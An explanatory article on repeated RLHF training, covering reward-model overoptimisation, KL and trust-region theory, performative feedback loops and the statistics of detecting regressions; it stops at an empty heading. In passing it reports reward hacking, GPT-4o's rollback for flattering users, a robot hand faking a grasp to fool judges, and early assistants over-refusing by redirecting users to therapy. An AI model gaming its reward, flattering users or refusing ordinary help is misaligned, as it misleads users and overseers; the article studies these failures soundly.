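# Small updates and continuous monitoring in repeated RLHF training

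## How repeated RLHF rounds work and where a regression can enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People compare pairs of responses, and the developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then trains the language model to write responses that the second model scores highly. Companies that run chat assistants repeatedly release a model, collect feedback on it and retrain it. Any update can make the model worse at something, which engineers call a regression. Two common precautions are to change the model only a little at a time and to monitor it closely enough to withdraw a bad update (a rollback).

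The score that training raises is only an estimate of what people want, so it can go up while the model gets worse. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) showed this with OpenAI models that summarise Reddit posts. The researchers trained several models against the same learned score, some lightly and some hard, and had human labellers compare the results with summaries written by the original posters. Light training improved the summaries, but harder training made them worse, until a higher score went with a lower human preference. One overtrained model summarised a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics with a line that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". That failure is easy to spot before release, but a regression is harder to catch when the text still reads well.

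### One round, from feedback to release

Researchers call the language model the policy. It assigns a probability, π(y|x), to every possible response *y* to a prompt *x*. At the start of a round, the current policy writes pairs of responses to many prompts, and human raters pick the better response in each pair. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) explain in *RLHF Workflow* that raters struggle to give a response an absolute score and find it easier to choose between two.

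The developer uses these choices to train the reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and puts out one number, r(x, y). The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

If the two scores are equal, raters should be equally likely to pick either response. A gap of 1 means that they should pick the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training minimises −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), averaged over the comparisons, where y_c is the response the rater chose and y_r the one the rater rejected. Only gaps between responses to the same prompt enter this loss, so it does not constrain the score of a response unlike any in the data.

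Then comes the reinforcement learning. The policy writes fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high scorers more probable. To stop the policy from running off after score alone, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, π_ref, which is usually the version at which training started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

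The second quantity is the KL divergence, measured in nats. At 2 nats, a typical response from the new policy is about seven times as probable under that policy as under the reference. The coefficient β sets the penalty per nat. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of response and keeps responses close to those in the reward model's training data. Lambert's chapter *Regularization*, in a textbook on RLHF, describes it as the most popular restraint of its kind as of 2026.

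The objective has an exact solution, and it shows what β does:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

With β at 0.1, if the reward model scores one response half a point too high, the optimal policy's odds of producing that response rather than another are multiplied by e⁵, or about 150. Real training does not reach this optimum, but it pushes the policy in that direction.

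The pushing happens through thousands of small changes to the model's weights, most often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) or a relative of it. PPO has its own brake. Let ρ be the probability of a response under the policy now, divided by its probability under the policy a moment ago, when the current batch began. Let A be the advantage, which is how far the response's score beat expectations. PPO maximises

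$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

If ε is 0.2, then once a good response has become 20% more probable, raising its probability further in the same batch doesn't improve the objective. (Most implementations apply the ratio to each token rather than to the whole response.) The next batch measures change from the new policy. Twenty batches of 20% each would make the response 38 times as probable, so clipping slows the change but doesn't limit the total.

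The developer then tests the candidate and releases it if it passes. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole cycle for the AI characters on Meta's Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For each of 15 versions, Meta gathered conversations and ratings, retrained the reward models, trained the policy first on good examples and then by reinforcement learning, and ran offline tests. From the public launch onwards, Meta also A/B tested each new version by giving it to randomly chosen users while others kept the old one. Conversations with the released model supplied data for the next version.

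### Why developers repeat the round

The reward model learns from responses that an earlier policy wrote. Training then changes the policy, and the better training works, the less the new responses look like the old ones. The reward model therefore ends up scoring text unlike its training data. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) says repeated rounds address this problem by training the reward model on fresh comparisons of the latest policy's responses.

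In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic measured the decay. They split their human comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and trained policies against only one of them. At first, both reward models' scores showed similar improvement in the policy. After about 150,000 training samples the scores diverged, and the reward model used for training gave the higher ones. The researchers attributed this to a shortage of data on high-scoring responses. To remedy it, they collected comparisons on their best current policies, mixed them with the old data and retrained everything roughly once a week.

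Meta's records show the same decay over months. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with raters on 72.5% of the pairs in its own latest batch of logged conversations, but on only 57.2% of the pairs in October's batch. On live chats between raters and characters, its agreement fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, about the level of random guessing. After October's data was added, the next reward model reached 72.1% on October's logged conversations and 64.4% on its live chats. The policy may not account for all of the fall, since the product and the conversations also changed over those weeks. The reward model that guides a round is always trained on data from before that round, so retraining it corrects errors that appeared in the last round but not new ones that appear in the coming round.

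### Three meanings of a small step

Nie and colleagues write that steps must be "large enough to ensure progress but small enough to avoid overfitting". Few people would dispute this, partly because "step" can mean at least three things.

| Term | What it measures | What mainly sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser step | One change to the model's weights | Learning rate, clipping |
| Round distance | How far the policy moves between one round and the next, usually in KL divergence | Number of optimiser steps, KL penalty, choice of reference policy |
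| Update interval | Time or amount of feedback between releases | Release schedule |

Anthropic's weekly training is a good example of how these come apart. The update interval was short. But Bai and colleagues set the KL coefficient at only 0.001 and reported divergences that were typically below 100 nats. Even at 100 nats the penalty would have cost 0.1 points of reward, the gap at which the Bradley-Terry model predicts a preference of 52.5% to 47.5%. They thought themselves that the penalty might be unnecessary. Dong and colleagues take from the same training curves an average probability ratio above e²⁵, or about 72 billion, between the trained policy and the initial one. That sounds wilder than it is, because a response contains many words and 25 nats over 250 word-pieces is a tenth of a nat each. It is still a long way to travel in a model that the developer replaces every week. (Each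 round there trained a new model from the original starting point, so these figures give the distance from that start and not the gap between one week's model and the next.)

Small optimiser steps can still move the policy a long way in one round. Wolf and colleagues used a learning rate of one millionth but took 6,000 steps in every round. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that without a KL penalty, divergence from the initial policy grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so ten times as many steps produces about a hundred times the divergence.

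Penalizing the policy's distance from a fixed starting model limits total drift. Meta instead measured the distance from a moving average of the initial and later checkpoints. Because a moving reference can follow the policy, many short rounds can add up to a large drift from the starting model.

The mathematical case for small steps is mostly about how far the policy moves in each round. But an update with a small KL divergence can still be harmful, because, as Gao and colleagues point out, a tiny but well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially. If an update moves the policy by 20 nats on one prompt in a thousand and doesn't change it on the rest, the average divergence is only 0.02 nats. That average is a poor measure of the update's potential harm if the one prompt comes from someone in a medical emergency.

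### How an update makes a model worse

So far r(x, y) has stood for a single model of human choices, but many current systems use several signals instead. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the response, each with its own weight. Meta based its main reward on raters' comparisons and used predictions of whether a user would continue the chat or give a thumbs-up to help select training examples. In mathematics, software can check the answer without a rater. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, another chapter of the textbook, that the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is unknown outside the companies.

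The Reddit summaries failed because of overoptimisation, which means training continued past the point where a higher score still meant a better response. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual course, in which the learned score nearly always rises while true quality rises for a time and then often falls. The effects can be less obvious than garbled text. Early assistants at Anthropic told users to seek therapy or professional help at any sign of displeasure, and Bai and colleagues concluded that they had overoptimised for harmlessness and trained too little for helpfulness.

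Training can also make a model forget skills that the reward does not measure. On MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, the seventh version of Meta's character model scored 50.5%, against 68.0% for the general-purpose Llama model of the same size. On MBPP, a programming test, it scored 66.6% against 86.0%. These gaps built up over all of the character training, and they may partly reflect skills that this training never tried to build. Lambert cites experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the KL divergence from the starting model closely predicted forgetting (R² = 0.96). This is a reason to care about how far each round moves the model, even when the reward is sound.

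Changing the mix of rewards can cause a regression even when no single reward is faulty. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o with several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had to roll the update back within days because the model flattered people. A quirk in a single reward can also grow over repeated rounds. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a run of goblin and gremlin metaphors to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality setting, which scored responses with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. The metaphors spread to responses without the setting, and text containing them then went into the training data for later models.

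Software bugs can also cause a regression, without any of the mechanisms above. A reward with the wrong sign, or a filter that drops the wrong half of the data, can spoil a round of any size. Such bugs are often easier to find than a problem like the goblins, because they make a training measure or test score jump or drop sharply and can be traced to one change.

Users' questions can change too. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier. An update that would have been harmless a year ago may do harm now, and a test set from last year will not show it.

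### Where monitoring can catch it

Developers can first detect a regression during training, by tracking the KL divergence and the reward and by scoring the policy with a second reward model not used in training, as Anthropic did with its split data. However, Bai and colleagues acknowledge that two reward models of the same kind may share the same errors.

The next step is offline testing on fixed sets of prompts. Meta used standard benchmarks and also counted needless refusals, emojis, preachy answers and failures to follow instructions. Such tests are easy to repeat after every round and expose no users to the model, but they detect only the problems someone thought to measure. Hands-on testing partly fills that gap. At OpenAI, experienced staff talk to each candidate model at length in what the company calls "vibe checks". These can reveal faults nobody has identified yet, but the company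 must then weigh staff impressions against measured results.

An A/B test tries the new model on real users while most people keep the old one. Meta usually gave 10% of traffic to the new model and 10% to the comparison group for a week. This measures what users do and which responses they like, but not whether the responses were good for them.

After release, user complaints and the full volume of traffic can reveal rare faults, but by then everyone has the model. Complaints about an overfamiliar tone led OpenAI to examine GPT-5.1's verbal habits, and it found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch. OpenAI traced the cause only after GPT-5.4, when GPT-5.5 was already in training, and GPT-5.5 had the same habit. If monitoring takes longer than the interval between updates, a regression can carry over into the next round.

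### Simulated raters

Finding where overoptimisation begins is expensive with real people because it requires human judgements at many points along many training runs. Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by replacing the people with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights), which they called the gold reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as the winner, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained policies to increase a small model's score, the proxy reward, and used the gold reward to check whether the responses had really improved. The gold model is usually much larger than the proxy, to imitate the way human preferences are too complex for any reward model to capture fully.

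Wolf and colleagues applied the method to repeated rounds. In each of four rounds, a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled new responses to 1,000 prompts. The proxy models had 70 million and 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million. They repeated the experiment eight times for nearly every design, which most laboratories could not do with human labellers.

Simulations with a gold model leave out most of what makes human feedback difficult to work with. A gold model gives the same verdict every time, whereas researchers in the Reddit project who judged the same pairs of summaries agreed with one another only 73% of the time. A gold model's standard for a good assistant also never changes, and flattery affects its verdict only if it happens to score flattering answers higher. These simulations are therefore good evidence about overoptimisation against a fixed standard,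 but provide very little evidence about shifting users or raters who approve of the wrong thing.

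## The theoretical case for small steps

The oldest argument for small steps comes from reinforcement learning in games and robotics, where each action a policy takes changes the situation it faces next. A new policy may look better in the situations the old one reached, but lead to different ones and do badly there. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far a policy can move before that risk outweighs the expected gain.

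### A guarantee for cautious updates

Their algorithm, conservative policy iteration, does not replace the old policy π with a promising candidate π′. It mixes the two:

$$\pi_{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\pi + \alpha\,\pi'$$

With α at 0.05, the new policy follows the candidate 5% of the time. Let Ā be the candidate's average advantage, meaning how much better its actions are than the old policy's in the situations that the old policy meets. The change in expected reward, η, then has a floor:

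$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}}) - \eta(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\bar A - \frac{2\alpha\gamma m}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right)$$

Here γ, the discount factor, runs from 0 to just under 1 and sets how much later rewards count. The number m is the size of the candidate's largest average advantage or disadvantage in any one situation. The term with Ā is the gain if the situations stayed the same, and the subtracted term is the most that a change in situations can reduce it. For small α, the gain grows in proportion to α and the possible loss in proportion to α², so if Ā is positive, a small enough step is safe. Kakade and Langford show that if R is the largest possible reward, α = (1−γ)Ā/4R guarantees a gain of at least Ā²/8R.

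The guarantee is very conservative. With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and Ā = 0.1, the safe α is 0.0025 and the guaranteed gain is 0.00125. The theorem doesn't rule out a loss of 0.8 or more from a full switch to the candidate. Such a loss need not happen, although Kakade and Langford note that the lower bound is exact in some two-situation problems.

Nobody trains a large neural network by mixing it with another in this way. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the result to any pair of policies:

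$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}}) \ge L_{\pi}(\pi_{\text{new}}) - C\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}(\pi, \pi_{\text{new}}), \qquad C = \frac{4m\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

L is a forecast of the new policy's reward, based on the new policy's choice of actions but the old policy's mix of situations. The divergence is measured in the situation where the two policies differ most, and m is now the largest advantage of any single action. If the policy doesn't change, both sides are equal. Any update that raises the right-hand side must therefore raise the true reward, so a developer who repeats such updates with exact estimates never lowers it.

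With γ = 0.99 and m = 1, C is 39,600, so even a divergence of a thousandth of a nat carries a penalty of about 40 points of reward. Schulman and colleagues acknowledged that the theory would make steps very small. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, caps the average divergence instead of penalising the maximum, and they called this a heuristic approximation. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) later derived a bound that uses an average divergence, and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) showed that the worst-case loss from an update under such a cap has a nonzero limit that depends on the cap. Recent work on language models, such as *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still starts from the 2015 bound.

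### One response to one prompt

Ordinary RLHF is simpler than robotics. The prompts come from a fixed collection, the policy writes one response to each, and the episode ends. If the whole response counts as one action, it has no later situation to affect. Then γ and C are both 0, and the forecast L equals the new policy's true reward. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong et al., 2023) builds its theory of RLHF on this one-step setting, called a contextual bandit.

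Some recent papers keep the penalty anyway. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) states the bound for models trained on answers that software can check, using the divergence at the prompt where it is largest. With exact averages, a one-response task doesn't need that penalty. Staying close still helps with sampling, because an estimate made from the old policy's responses must weight each one by how much more or less likely the new policy is to produce it, and a few very large weights can dominate the estimate. This is a reason to keep the policy close to the one that generated the current batch, but not to limit the round distance, because training keeps drawing fresh responses.

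The classical worry applies again when a response affects what happens next. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) applies the old bound to agents, whose actions change what they see. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a simulator of diabetes patients. A policy that usually gives slightly less insulin than the baseline is close to it at every decision, yet the patients' glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. In the paper's experiments, policies trained with a KL penalty on the actions did not beat the baseline (a true reward of −73,400 against −72,600), while those trained with a penalty on changes in the situations reached scored about −48,000.

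A deployed assistant is somewhere between the two cases. The prompts are fixed within a round, but people who have used this month's model will ask next month's model different questions and may judge its answers differently.

### The reward model's error on new responses

In RLHF, caution is warranted even when γ is 0, because the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's responses move away from those the raters compared.

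Let δ be the reward model's error on a response, its score minus the score that raters' judgements would support. Let e be the root-mean-square of δ on the old policy's responses, and let ρ be a response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The mean error on the new policy's responses is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\delta] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\rho\,\delta] \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\rho^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\delta^2]} \;=\; e\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$$

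The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of (ρ−1)² over the old policy's responses, which equals the average of ρ² minus 1. It is zero when the policies are identical and grows very fast as the new policy puts more probability on responses that the old one rarely produced.

The table below gives the bound for e = 0.2. The third column shows a pattern of errors that reaches the bound exactly if the new policy produces only the overrated responses.

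| χ² | Largest possible mean error | Errors that produce it | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | Every response scores 0.2 too high | 0 nats |
| 3 | 0.4 | A quarter of responses score 0.4 too high | 1.4 nats |
| 99 | 2.0 | One response in a hundred scores 2 too high | 4.6 nats |

In the last row, the reward model is perfect on 99% of the old policy's responses, so it would probably do very well on an accuracy test that used them. After training, it predicts that raters will prefer the new responses 88% of the time, when raters actually see no difference. A random change would be very unlikely to shift the policy toward the 1% of responses that the model overrates, but training favors high-scoring responses, including those that are overrated.

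A developer can't use the bound to decide where to stop. The chi-squared divergence is always at least e^KL − 1, where e is the base of natural logarithms, so at 20 nats the largest possible error is above 4,400 points. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained policies past 20 nats, and those policies became better assistants. Real reward models generalise to unfamiliar text much better than they would in the worst case, and how much better has to be measured.

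Laidlaw and colleagues turned the same reasoning into a floor on the true reward. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation c across the responses of a base policy, and measure each reward's gain in standard deviations:

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{c}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy reward rises by one standard deviation. If the policy moved by a χ² of 1, the true reward must have risen by at least half a standard deviation. If it moved by a χ² of 4, the true reward may have fallen by as much as a quarter of a standard deviation. The theorem therefore supports choosing updates that gain a lot of score per unit of movement, which seems a better rule than a flat limit on movement. Its weakness is that nobody knows the correlation without measuring the true reward.

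They also tried penalising χ² instead of KL in a simulated RLHF task, with a larger reward model as the true reward. The starting policy scored 16.37. Training with no penalty cut this to 9.16, the usual KL penalty raised it to 16.81, and the χ² penalty raised it to 16.94. Each figure is a median of five runs at the best penalty strength. Using a penalty made a large difference, but χ² beat KL by only 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 among the KL runs, so the result is weak evidence for switching to χ².

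### Splitting the distance into rounds

Small rounds do nothing by themselves if the reward model stays the same. The exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β). Suppose a developer trains for k rounds, takes each round's result as the next reference policy, and never updates the reward model. The factors multiply:

$$\pi_k(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\,\exp\big(k\,r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

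Four small updates at β = 0.4 end at exactly the same policy as one large update at β = 0.1. Xiong and colleagues keep the original model as the reference throughout, so their algorithm optimises the penalised objective. They contrast this with resetting the reference every round, which resembles optimising the reward with no penalty.

Fresh feedback changes this, because each new reward model is trained on responses from the policy it is about to score. Suppose responses differ in one normally distributed trait, and training shifts its average by three standard deviations. The gain in score can exceed the true gain by at most the standard deviation of the reward model's errors times √χ². If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, this limit is 18 points for a single jump. For three shifts of one standard deviation, each with a new and equally accurate reward model, the limit is 0.26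 points per shift, or 0.79 in total. Further splitting lowers the total towards 0.6 but never below it.

Gao and colleagues reached a similar result from experimental curves. In their simulations, the gold reward after one round of reinforcement learning followed R = d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The coefficient a describes the early improvement and b the later damage. If a developer covers the same distance in k rounds of d/k each, with a new reward model every time, the rounds add up to

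$$R = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives a − b log(d/k) − b = 0, so the best total distance is

$$d^* = k\,e^{\,a/b - 1}$$

As a toy case, let a = 1, b = 0.3 and d = 10, which is 100 nats from the start. One round gives a gold reward of about 3.1, and four rounds give 7.3. The reward from a single round peaks at d = 10.3, so further training would add almost nothing, and by d = 28 the policy would be no better than the model it started from. With four rounds, the reward peaks at 12.4, when d = 41. A developer can stop near the peak by watching the distance or by using a KL penalty, which in these experiments acted much like stopping early.

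Gao and colleagues state two assumptions behind these numbers, that the coefficients stay the same from round to round and that the distances d can be summed across rounds. The formula also can't hold for very short rounds, since the log k term would then make reward grow without limit as rounds are added. Wolf and colleagues later ran simulations to test whether extra rounds help as much as the formula predicts.

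The formula leaves out the cost of collecting new labels. Its constant coefficients imply that every round has enough of them to train a reward model as good as the first. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A team with 4,000 comparisons can't simply divide them among ten rounds and train each reward model on 400, although it can pool old data with new.

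*A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion for tasks in which software checks the answers without error. The guaranteed gain in one round is √κ times the spread of rewards, minus an estimation error that shrinks as the policy generates more responses. Here κ is the χ² limit on the round. A smaller κ means a smaller gain, which sampling error can hide more easily. If a developer halves the intended gain per round and other conditions stay the same, each round needs twice as many responses for the guarantee. Reaching the same final level also takes twice as many rounds, so the total number of responses is four times as large. With a perfect reward, there would be no overoptimisation to justify the extra responses.

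More rounds also leave some errors unchanged. One is selection on noise, which Gao and colleagues include in the coefficient a. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, the highest scores are partly due to luck. If both are normally distributed and the noise has a quarter of the variance of true quality, only 80% of an apparent gain is real, however the developer divides the training. Another error comes from the gap between what raters choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand that learned to appear to grasp a ball because that satisfied the people judging it. If the same people labeled it again from the same angle, they would still approve.

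### When no single mistake is costly

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defends frequent retraining on different grounds in *Low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters very little and only average behaviour over a long time is important. The developer then doesn't have to foresee every hard case. The model may do badly on new inputs for a while, but its mistakes become training data, and it improves before their cumulative harm is large.

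Suppose one decision can cost at most c, and the system makes m decisions before the developer can train on the results of the first. Over T decisions, Christiano's target is a total shortfall, compared with a well-aligned model, of order

$$c\, m\, \sqrt{T}$$

The shortfall per decision is c·m/√T, which shrinks as T grows. Ignoring the constant factor, with c = 1, a delay of m = 1,000 decisions and T = 100 million decisions, the shortfall is 0.1 per decision. Cutting the delay to 100 decisions reduces it to 0.01. This supports a short update interval, but it does not require the policy to change only a little between versions.

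The delay is long for a popular product. An assistant that answers 100 million messages a day and is retrained weekly gives 700 million answers before its first correction, all from the same model with the same faults. The argument fails outright if one answer can do serious harm, as with a wrong drug dose, because retraining afterwards doesn't help the person who took it.

Christiano discusses two other limits of the argument. The √T rate is proven only for convex problems, in which every downhill path leads to the same lowest value. Training neural networks is not a convex problem, though he thinks something similar holds in practice. More seriously for RLHF, the argument assumes a good training objective. He uses the low-stakes setting to separate the problem of finding one from everything else. If people can't tell that a decision is bad, they won't mark it down, and he warns that a situation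 can deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that nobody understands. Retraining more often on that feedback would only speed up the deterioration.

### When users react to the model

The arguments so far treat people's questions and preferences as fixed. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models that change the data they will next be trained on. In its example, a bank charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Retraining on the new defaults produces another model, which changes borrowers' behaviour again.

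Repeated retraining may settle at a stable point, a model that is the best one for the data it produces. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges to such a point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (it curves upwards everywhere around a single minimum) and the data change little enough when the model changes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states that the data's sensitivity to the model must be less than the strength of the convexity divided by the smoothness constant. If any of these assumptions fails, convergence is no longer guaranteed.

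A stable model is not necessarily a good one. In a coin-flip example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome shifts partly towards the model's prediction. Suppose the model's parameter is θ, the bias is 0.2 without any reaction, and the reaction adds 0.25 per unit of θ. Each retraining then sets θ to 0.2 + 0.25θ. Starting from 0.2, θ rises to 0.25, then 0.2625, and converges to about 0.267. The average error is lowest at 0.4, which retraining never reaches. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which retraining converges to the worst available point. Even the point with the lowest error may not be desirable. In the coin-flip example, the error is lower at 0.4 because the model pushes the outcomes further from even odds, which makes them easier to predict. An assistant could likewise raise its ratings by making its users easier to please.

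Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extend the theory to settings where both the rewards and the situations a policy faces react to that policy. Repeated retraining converges if the objective includes a quadratic penalty that is strong enough relative to the reaction, and small gradient steps also work under similar conditions. In a problem with ten states, a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward sensitivity of only 0.01, their sufficient condition requires a huge penalty coefficient, about 76,000. This penalty also doesn't hold the policy near its previous version, as a KL penalty can. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) obtains comparable conditions when the environment adapts slowly, which is probably closer to how users behave. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement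 Learning* (2025) points out that the earlier retraining methods aim for stable policies, which can be suboptimal, and proposes a method that seeks the optimum directly.

None of these theorems covers a large language model, but a simple calculation shows how small steps can help. Suppose that moving the policy by one unit moves the next round's training target by h units. Full retraining multiplies any distance from the stable point by h each round, while moving only a fraction α of the way to the target multiplies it by 1 − α(1 − h). If users push back against changes and h = −1.5, full retraining overshoots the stable point by more each round, but half-steps multiply the distance by −0.25 and the policy quickly settles. If users come to want more of whatever they get and h = 1.5, half-steps multiply the distance by 1.25, so the policy still moves away from the stable point, but more slowly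 than under full retraining. Small steps can therefore prevent overcorrection, but they only slow the drift caused by a self-reinforcing preference, such as one for flattery, which gives people more time to notice it.

### What a KL limit can miss

Most of these results rely on a worst case or on χ², whereas developers usually track average KL. Two updates with the same average KL can have very different χ². The earlier example of 20 nats on one prompt in a thousand averages only 0.02 nats, but its average χ² is at least 485,000. A small, smooth change of 0.02 nats on every prompt has a χ² of about 0.04, since χ² is roughly twice the KL divergence for such changes. With a reward model error of 0.2, the bound on the mean error is about 0.204 for the evenly spread change and at least 139 for the concentrated one.

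A rare change in the responses to a single prompt can also leave the divergence small. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) approximates the divergence as α log(α/q) for a policy that behaves normally except that, a fraction α of the time, it writes a response whose original probability was q. Raising a response's probability from one in a billion to one in a thousand produces a divergence of only about 0.013 nats. A service that sends ten million responses to such prompts a day would then send 10,000 of the new kind.

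Whether training rewards the policy for doing this depends on the reward model's largest errors. Kwa and colleagues distinguish light-tailed errors, whose probability falls at least exponentially with their size, from heavy-tailed errors, whose probability falls more slowly. They proved that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original policy. If the heavy tail comes from errors and true quality is light-tailed, such a policy can achieve this without being any better than the original.

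The table shows an example in which the reward model overrates a response by more than t with probability 1/t³, and the new policy writes such responses with probability 1/t.

| Overrated by more than | Old frequency | New frequency | KL divergence | χ² | Rise in mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 nats | 100 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 0.013 nats | 1,000 | 1.5 |
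| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0017 nats | 10,000 | 1.5 |

As t grows, the false gain stays the same while the KL divergence shrinks to zero, so under any KL penalty, however strong, some of these policies still have a net gain. If the errors had an exponential tail, the same change in policy would require a KL divergence of close to one nat however large t became, and a strong enough penalty could outweigh the false gain.

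Kwa and colleagues checked two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model, and used the larger one to score another 16,000 strings written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, except for the larger model's scores on random text, which were ambiguous. Because sampling rarely reaches the extremes, they also searched for strings that the larger model overrated. A policy that used the best find 1% of the time would have moved about 13 nats to gain only 0.026 points. So the catastrophe is possible in principle, but they did not find it in those models. The theory also predicts that true quality keeps rising as the penalty weakens if errors are light-tailed, but this requires errors that are independent of quality, and they think real reward models violate that. They also expect that heavy-tailed errors could appear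 in future rewards, since heavy tails are common elsewhere. Rewards based on money earned or hours of use would be an obvious place to look, and capping the reward removes this particular danger.

In the table, χ² grows as KL shrinks, so a χ² limit would catch changes that the KL limit misses. Estimating χ² from the old policy's responses is not feasible when the response that matters appears once in a billion. Estimating it from the new policy's responses is much easier, because χ² also equals the average of ρ under the new policy, minus 1. In the middle row, a few thousand of the new policy's responses would probably include several that have become a million times more probable, provided the sample includes the prompts that trigger them.

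## The statistics of detecting a regression

Small updates limit the harm that each one can do, but they also make that harm harder to detect. To monitor an update, a developer compares two noisy averages, such as the share of users who complain about the old model and the share who complain about the new one. The closer the two shares are, the more users the developer needs to tell a real difference from chance.

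### How many users a test needs

Suppose a developer gives the new model to n randomly chosen users and leaves another n on the old one. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, describe a rule of thumb for n that researchers and companies both use widely:

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here σ² is the variance of the measure across users, and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 16 comes from the conventional 5% false alarm rate, which requires a difference of 1.96 standard errors, and the conventional 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ, which requires another 0.84. The difference between the two averages has a variance of 2σ²/n, so n is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ², or about 15.7σ²/δ².

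If 5% of users complain, the variance is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. Detecting a rise of 0.5 percentage points then takes about 30,000 users per group, and detecting a rise of 0.05 points takes about 3 million. If the developer splits an update that would add 0.5 points into ten that add 0.05 points each, testing all ten takes 30 million users per group, a thousand times as many as testing the single large update.

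Even large increases in rare harms are hard to detect. If a harm doubles from one user in 100,000 to two, detecting the change takes about 2.4 million users per group. The largest chat services have enough users for that, but most developers don't.

A test that is too small can also mislead. With 30,000 users per group, the test has only about a 20% chance of detecting an update that raises complaints by 0.2 points. The rest of the time, the developer sees no significant difference and may wrongly conclude that there is no regression.

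### Testing both models on the same prompts

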